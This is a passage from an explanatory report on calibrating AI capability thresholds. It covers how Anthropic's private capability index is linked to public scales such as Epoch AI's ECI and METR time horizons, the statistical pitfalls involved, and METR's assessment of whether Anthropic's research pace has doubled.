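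A mistake about an anchor model can change the size of the scale's unit. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by the statistical consultant Alexander Barry, reports that Anthropic's first chart gave a score of 130 to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI uses the June 2024 release, but Anthropic used the October release of the same name. Anthropic corrected this in its next system card. The October version is 0.16 higher on the Rosetta scale. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, the mistake would have made each Rosetta unit equal to about 29 points instead of 24, and raised a threshold of 40 hours on METR's scale from 167 to 171.

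A threshold on the pace of progress avoids these problems. Changing the scale's unit multiplies the earlier and later pace by the same number, so their ratio stays the same, and shifting the scale changes neither pace. Epoch AI likewise says that changes in its own index's rate of increase are meaningful, although the absolute rate is not. Anthropic can therefore measure a doubling in pace on a private scale with no link to the public one. However, if the scale is stretched more at the top than at the bottom, steady progress would look like acceleration.

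### Tasks that every model fails

If no model passes any of the threshold tasks, linking can't determine how hard they are, only that they are hard for current models. Raising the estimated difficulty always brings the predicted scores closer to zero, so the best fit to the data alone is an infinite difficulty. Any finite estimate comes from an extra assumption in the fitting method, such as the penalty on extreme values in the Rosetta fit.

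For example, three models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 might all score zero on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The fitted difficulty is the one that minimises the squared errors in the three scores plus a penalty, which is some weight times the difficulty squared.

| Weight of the penalty | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.3 |
| 0.001 | 5.6 |
| 0.0001 | 6.7 |
| 0 | Infinite |

On the Rosetta scale, making the penalty ten times weaker would move the cut score by more than 25 ECI points with the same data. A Bayesian fit has the same problem because its prior assumptions about difficulty take the place of the penalty.

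The slope is also unknown. Suppose the best model has an ECI of 174 and its true success rate on the tasks is 1%, low enough that it fails them all. The cut score for an 80% requirement is about 202 with ARC-AGI's slope, which models would reach in two years at the recent pace, and about 249 with WeirdML's slope, which would take more than five years. If the tasks are all about equally hard, the curve could be much steeper than either, and the next model might pass most of them. Zero scores from every model are therefore weak evidence that a threshold is distant.

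The same problem probably inflates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks on the Rosetta scale. For a dangerous capability, this error is unsafe because it puts the cut score too high. A general index would then show a model well below the threshold when the model is close to it or has already reached it.

### Calibration with few models

School testing services calibrate questions on large numbers of pupils, but AI evaluators have far fewer test takers and often far more questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) also describes the abilities of AI models as skewed or clustered, unlike those of the populations that the standard software was designed for.

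Jiang and colleagues simulated test results under 18,000 sets of conditions, based on six widely used benchmarks, and compared four ways of fitting the curves. Because they had generated the data, they knew the true values the methods should recover. The traditional methods could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle large benchmarks, but gave unreliable difficulty estimates and rankings when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve.

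These simulations used single questions, while Epoch AI and Anthropic fit average scores on whole benchmarks, so the results don't carry over exactly. They apply more directly to a developer that calibrates fifty secret tasks one by one on a dozen of its own models. Anthropic's 300 models also provide less information than 300 separate models would, because some are the same model at different settings and share most of their strengths and weaknesses.

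### Predicting time horizons from the index

In the spring of 2026, Barry tried to use the AECI from outside Anthropic. Anthropic had published the scores only as a chart, so he read the values off it. He then fitted a straight line between the AECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon for earlier Claude models, and used it to predict the time horizons of two new ones.

| Model | Predicted horizon at 50% success | Predicted horizon at 80% success |
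|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |

In effect, the Claude models that METR had tested linked Anthropic's private index to METR's public scale, because they had scores on both. Nobody outside Anthropic needed to see the private tasks. A developer could publish a cut score on its private index and let others convert it to hours in the same way.

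The line had an R² above 0.99 at 50% success, which is less impressive than it sounds because there were few models and both measures rise with every generation. Ho and colleagues gave a similar warning about FrontierMath scores, which predicted time horizons with an R² of 0.97 from only about ten models.

As Barry had expected, later measurements could not properly test the 50% predictions, because both are above the 16 hours that METR could measure reliably. The 80% predictions are within that range, so they are easier to test. The predictions imply that the 50% horizon is about seven times the 80% horizon, compared with 5.5 times for GPT-5. If that ratio holds for newer models, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% adds about 13 ECI points to a cut score instead of 11.

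### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. METR, which took no payment, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

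METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is the AECI, and estimates based on it vary with the choice of models and method.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
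|---|---|
| METR's main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 |

The interval for the main estimate includes a threshold of 2, so on this evidence Anthropic's pace is about as likely as not to have doubled. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the lower estimate across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Outsiders can't tell which is right without more models scored on both public and internal tests.

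Access to unreleased models also affects the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares METR's 1.9 with an earlier Anthropic estimate of about 1.7 and attributes the increase to recent internal models. He writes that, with released models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to compare these possibilities. A jump alone did not fit the points, but a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one fitted well. The difference matters for a threshold on speed. A developer might get a one-off jump by starting to train a larger class of model, while a lasting increase would keep shortening the time available to prepare safeguards.

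METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration AI had caused. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, and other causes would account for the rest of the rise to 1.9. Anthropic is almost at a doubling if the rule counts the whole increase as long as AI plausibly caused it, but would still be some way off if the rule counts only AI's contribution.

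Researchers also disagree about how much faster staff must work to double the pace of AI progress. In April, Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times that gain. Cotra's estimate is far lower, at about ten times normal productivity. She reasons that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, because growth in computing power also supplies part of AI progress. If human work and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding those improvements, researchers would have to work at the square of that speed, or four to nine times as fast. She raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first. Staff now informally report a gain of about twelve times, which is enough by Cotra's estimate but well short of Anthropic's. Productivity surveys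 therefore can't show whether the threshold has been met.

Anthropic's statements were more cautious than METR's. In August it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the speedup exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again found no sustained doubling of research speed due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

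The uncertainty range is 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless, but a rule with a sharp limit at 2 makes it decisive. It would be more informative to publish the probability that the pace has doubled and to say in advance what probability would trigger stronger safeguards.

Readers can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely, but says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

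### Private tasks and public comparison

Companies have good reasons to keep threshold tasks private. As with the virology test, published tasks could end up in training data, and some are hazardous in themselves. Others would show competitors what a company is working on, and helping everyone catch up is a real drawback if the worry is that AI research is going too fast.

Because the tasks are private, only the developer can determine whether a model has passed the threshold, and only for models it chooses to test. A government couldn't apply Anthropic's threshold to another company's model. Outsiders also can't see which benchmarks went into the index, although Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the index's largest source of uncertainty. Secret evidence also makes weak arguments harder to spot. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's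 February risk report relied heavily on evidence that was not public, including internal research tests and a staff survey. METR (2026), which had access to some of this evidence, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

A developer can restore much of the comparability without publishing its private tasks. The most direct way is to test public models on them. Open-weight models are especially suitable because the developer can run them on its own computers, whereas testing a competitor's closed model means sending that competitor the tasks. Suppose three open models with ECI scores of 150, 158 and 165 pass 10%, 25% and 50% of the threshold tasks. The tasks then have a difficulty of 165 and a slope of about 0.15 on the public scale, and applying the rule for one task gives a cut score of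 about 174 for an 80% requirement. The developer could publish that number with its error margin so that anyone could compare other models with it.

This works only if the open models pass some of the tasks. If they fail every task, the developer can add easier versions or give credit for intermediate steps, so that weaker models score above zero. The easier versions should require the same skills as the dangerous tasks, or the calibration will reflect a different ability.

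An outside evaluator can also hold both benchmark scores and results on its own tasks. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks from Anthropic. METR (2026) then tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 on some of its own tasks, and the same version appears in the assessment of Anthropic as "Model 3 Early". Models like this could link the AECI to outside tests if everyone uses the same version. dprkay found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between two internal versions and the public models with the same dates. In the worked example above, confusing two such versions of the stronger shared model would move the threshold by more than six points.

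An evaluator with this access could test the link before anyone relied on it by leaving out one shared model, linking the two scales using the rest, and predicting the missing model's public score from its private one. The best model to leave out is the strongest, because a capability threshold usually lies beyond all the shared models. If the prediction for that model is off by ten points, the link is too imprecise for a threshold further up the scale.
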